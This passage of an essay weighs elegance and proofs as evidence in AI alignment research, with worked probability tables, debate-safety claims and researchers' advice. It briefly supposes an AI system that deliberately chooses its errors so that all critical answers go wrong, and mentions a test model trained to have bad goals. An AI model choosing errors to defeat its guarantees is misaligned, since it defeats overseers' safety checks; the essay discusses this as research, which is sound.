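so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.6 to 9, and an elegant idea has a 15 per cent chance of holding up. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the ideas that hold up pass a small experiment, and 16 per cent of the rest do. Passing has a ratio of 5, which on its own raises the chance from 10 to 36 per cent. If the two signs are independent, their ratios multiply to 8, and an elegant idea that passes has a 47 per cent chance. We can check this by counting 1,000 ideas:

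| What the researcher knows about an idea | Hold up | Fail | Chance of holding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It is elegant | 40 | 225 | 15% |
| It passed the experiment | 80 | 144 | 36% |
| Both, if the signs are independent | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| Both, if elegant failures often pass | 32 | 90 | 26% |

Elegance and experimental success are independent signs if elegant ideas pass experiments as often as other ideas do, both among ideas that hold up and among ideas that fail. Experiments often break this condition. A researcher who has proved a theorem about one simple kind of network will naturally test the idea on that kind of network, where it will work even if it fails everywhere else. The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out a similar risk. Researchers like to test methods of supervising AI on tasks that people can easily check, but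 the methods may work unusually well on such tasks, which would hide their failures.

The last row of the table assumes that 40 per cent of elegant failures pass the experiment and only 8 per cent of other failures do, which keeps the pass rate for all failures at 16 per cent. An elegant idea that passes then has a 26 per cent chance of holding up, compared with 47 per cent for an inelegant one, so elegance is a bad sign among ideas that pass. Researchers can avoid this by running the experiment under conditions that the theory does not already cover.

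### When nobody can run the test

For some alignment ideas, as Altair and Soares argued, there is no safe experiment to run. Elegance then makes up a larger share of the evidence, but that is no reason to be more confident in an elegant idea. In the example, elegance supplies about 23 per cent of the evidence when the experiment is available (measured by logarithms, so that ratios add instead of multiplying). Without the experiment, it supplies all of the evidence, but the chance that the idea holds up is still 15 per cent.

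John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that researchers should focus on alignment problems that trial and error misses. Developers will probably solve the others, so most of the remaining danger comes from these. For example, laboratory tests of leaded petrol did not reveal its harm, which took decades of widespread use to appear. Developers can also miss a problem because they don't ask the right question. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

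This argument gives researchers a reason to value a solution to an untestable problem more highly, but no reason to think any proposed solution is more likely to work. In *You and Your Research*, Richard Hamming (1986) did not count time travel, teleportation and antigravity as important problems, whatever their rewards, because nobody had a "reasonable attack" on them. Elegant mathematics gives researchers plenty to do, and they can easily mistake that work for an attack. Even when researchers can't solve a whole problem by trial and error, they can sometimes restate it so that a smaller version gives them feedback.

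### What a proof can carry over

People who favour theory reply that a proof should count for more than other signs, because a theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions, however capable, whereas a test of today's models provides direct evidence only about those models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, makes the related point that tests can only show that failures exist, while theorists can ask whether safe alignment is achievable at all.

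Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, defended theory in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects AI to change sharply as it passes human ability, and there is no data yet from beyond that point. He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was fairly good at answering factual questions without making racist remarks. When his team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving hopes to model a superintelligent system mathematically and work out which supervision methods would succeed, though he says that no current method provably works at that scale. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda also holds that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as observations.

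If they are right, a proof could deserve far more weight than the 1.6 in the example. But it carries over to a stronger system only if its assumptions do. UK AISI has sketched what a developer would have to show before trusting a system trained by debate:

- Training taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the system plays it well.
- The system behaves similarly after release.
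- Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

Of the four claims, a theorem like Brown-Cohen and colleagues' mainly supports the one about what the game rewards. If the claims were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 per cent. A perfect proof of one claim would raise that only to 51 per cent.

The other claims could fail even if the theorem is correct. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training and so never learn the behaviour the theorem describes. Human judges might make the same mistake whenever a certain topic comes up. Guarantees from learning theory usually allow a small error rate and treat the errors as random. Suppose a system gets one answer in a thousand wrong, and ten of its million answers are critical. Random errors would affect at least one critical answer about 1 per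 cent of the time, but a system that could choose its errors could get all ten wrong.

A proof is most useful if people can check its assumptions before the strong AI system exists, and if the system could not deliberately violate them. In *Agent foundations*, Altair notes that physicists got nuclear reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But they were extrapolating from measurements of how neutrons behave in small amounts of material, and alignment theorists have few comparable measurements.

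Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make one such assumption explicit. They represent what people want as a collection of specific requirements, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others. They prove how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence that it will. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture people's intentions, and when learning will extend to requirements not used in training. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

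### Questions to ask about an elegant idea

Before committing to an elegant idea, a researcher should ask which kind of elegance it has, because each kind supports a different expectation. An idea that applies widely is more valuable if it succeeds, but not necessarily more likely to succeed. A theoretical guarantee covers only the quantity in the theorem, which for diffusion models was not image quality.

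It also helps to ask whether someone chose the main assumption because it fits the problem or because it makes the proof work. In the essay *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso distrusts results that appear only when some quantity becomes infinite. For example, a theorem guarantees that a standard method of random sampling will eventually give the right average, but nobody can reliably tell whether a particular run has been long enough. His other rule is to distrust mathematical approaches that seem promising but haven't produced impressive results. He learned this by spending years on Bayesian machine learning before deciding that it would never work. But he concedes that the neural tangent kernel, a theory of infinitely wide networks, led to μP. Anyone who had strictly applied his rule about infinity would have missed μP, one of the theory's most useful results, so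 the rule is better treated as a reason for caution than as a reason to reject a theory outright.

A third question is what the idea predicts about a current model. The critic who replied to Altair suggested that a theory of agents should at least make clear which parts of human behaviour it describes well and which badly. If an idea concerns only future systems, researchers can still test it on a problem they create deliberately. In one test that UK AISI proposes, a team trains a model to have bad goals, and other researchers apply an alignment method without knowing what the team did. A good theory of the method should predict how much of the bad behaviour will remain.

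Researchers can also remove the elegant part and see whether the method still works. Hamming once solved equations on an early digital computer by what he called a "rather crummy method". He wanted to show beyond question that digital machines could beat analogue ones, so he reworked the method and gave it an elegant theory. The results were no different, but the elegant version was more convincing and easier for others to build on, and it was known by his name for years. If an idea has no working method yet, a theorist can instead drop an assumption and check whether the proof still holds.

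### What experienced researchers advise

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, gives elegance more weight than most researchers do. In November 2025 he told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain, all at the same time. These support a "top-down belief" that keeps him working on an idea when an experiment contradicts it, because a bug may have caused the result.

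The worked example shows how strong such a belief has to be. A fifth of the ideas that hold up fail the small experiment, perhaps because of bugs. Failing it lowers an elegant idea's chance of holding up from 15 per cent to 4 per cent. Someone who began 80 per cent confident would still be 49 per cent confident, and could sensibly keep looking for a bug. But for a sense of beauty to raise that chance from 10 to 80 per cent, it would have to be 36 times as likely to favour an idea that holds up as one that doesn't. Sutskever's may be that reliable, but we can't tell from his successes how many other people held equally strong beliefs and were wrong.

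Hamming advised scientists to believe a theory enough to start working on it but doubt it enough to notice its flaws. He cited Darwin, who wrote down evidence against his own beliefs because he would otherwise forget it. Neel Nanda agrees that conviction helps people through setbacks, but he warns that they usually acquire it long before their intuitions are any good. When he wants to believe a beautiful hypothesis, he looks for what seems to be its weakest point and designs an experiment to test it.

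*Research Taste Exercises* (2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, focuses on how people learn taste. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so researchers get feedback on only a few ideas a year. At the rates in the worked example, a researcher would need results from about 900 ideas to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that elegance matters, which would take more than two centuries at four ideas a year.

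Olah suggests easier ways to get feedback, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas or watching how an idea you had turns out when other people try it. A mentor's rating may be unreliable, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than a coin toss. Mentors may also pass on their community's prejudices, so Olah advises researchers to ask how their community's taste has been wrong in recent years. Christian Szegedy, a co-inventor of batch normalization, replied that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias.

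### When trying ideas becomes cheap

Even a weak sign can save effort. Suppose someone has the 1,000 ideas in the table and enough money to develop 50 of them. Choosing at random would yield 5 that hold up, on average, and choosing elegant ones would yield 7 or 8. With enough money to develop all 1,000, they would find all 100 that hold up either way. A preference for elegance is therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of money or work, as it did when mathematicians had to work through every possible proof themselves.

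AI is making some attempts much easier. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear measure of success. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines, but a computer could still check it. Training very large models and observing systems over years of use are still slow and expensive.

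If AI ran the small experiment on all 1,000 ideas, 224 would pass, and 144 of those would later fail. Researchers would still have to choose which of the 224 to develop further, and elegance would help them choose only if the experiment had not already favoured elegant ideas.

A theorem may also become a weaker sign that an idea holds up. When a proof takes months, people seldom write one for an idea they haven't thought hard about. If AI could supply a theorem for 90 per cent of the ideas that hold up and 85 per cent of the rest, a theorem's likelihood ratio would be only 1.06. Researchers would then learn more from checking whether the theorem's assumptions fit the problem.

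An elegant idea can keep saving work after someone has found it because it can apply to other problems, while a brute-force answer usually solves only the problem at hand. Hamming resolved never again to solve an isolated problem except as an example of a class, and he found that abstraction often made the solution simpler.

### One researcher and a whole field

A researcher choosing a project should use a sign as weak as the 1.6 in the example only to choose between options that are otherwise close. A field can pursue many projects, so it also has to consider whether they will all fail for the same reason. Suppose an experimental approach has a 36 per cent chance of working and a theoretical one has 15 per cent, that the chances are independent, and that a few teams are enough to develop either. If every team chooses the experimental approach, the field's chance of success is 36 per cent.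 If some teams choose theory, despite its lower odds, the chance that at least one approach works rises to 1 − 0.64 × 0.85, or about 46 per cent.

Irving applies this reasoning at Resolution, which is starting with six areas, including complexity theory, agent foundations and the personalities that models adopt, and he hopes for a few successes. He says that the leading AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. They may be right that experiments will keep working beyond human-level AI, but he thinks people should "take both of those bets" and pursue theory as well.

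Individual researchers may not spread out across problems on their own. UK AISI observes that the most useful problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing. Because that is hard to see, people tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. UK AISI proposes writing out the full argument that a system is safe, finding the gaps, and funding experts from other fields to fill them.

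Different tastes also help a field spread its risk, as Kuhn argued. Sutskever told Patel that more copies of himself would bring diminishing returns. He also thinks language models resemble one another because developers train them on much the same data. If similar models choose more of the projects, a field could try many more ideas and still neglect the same ones.
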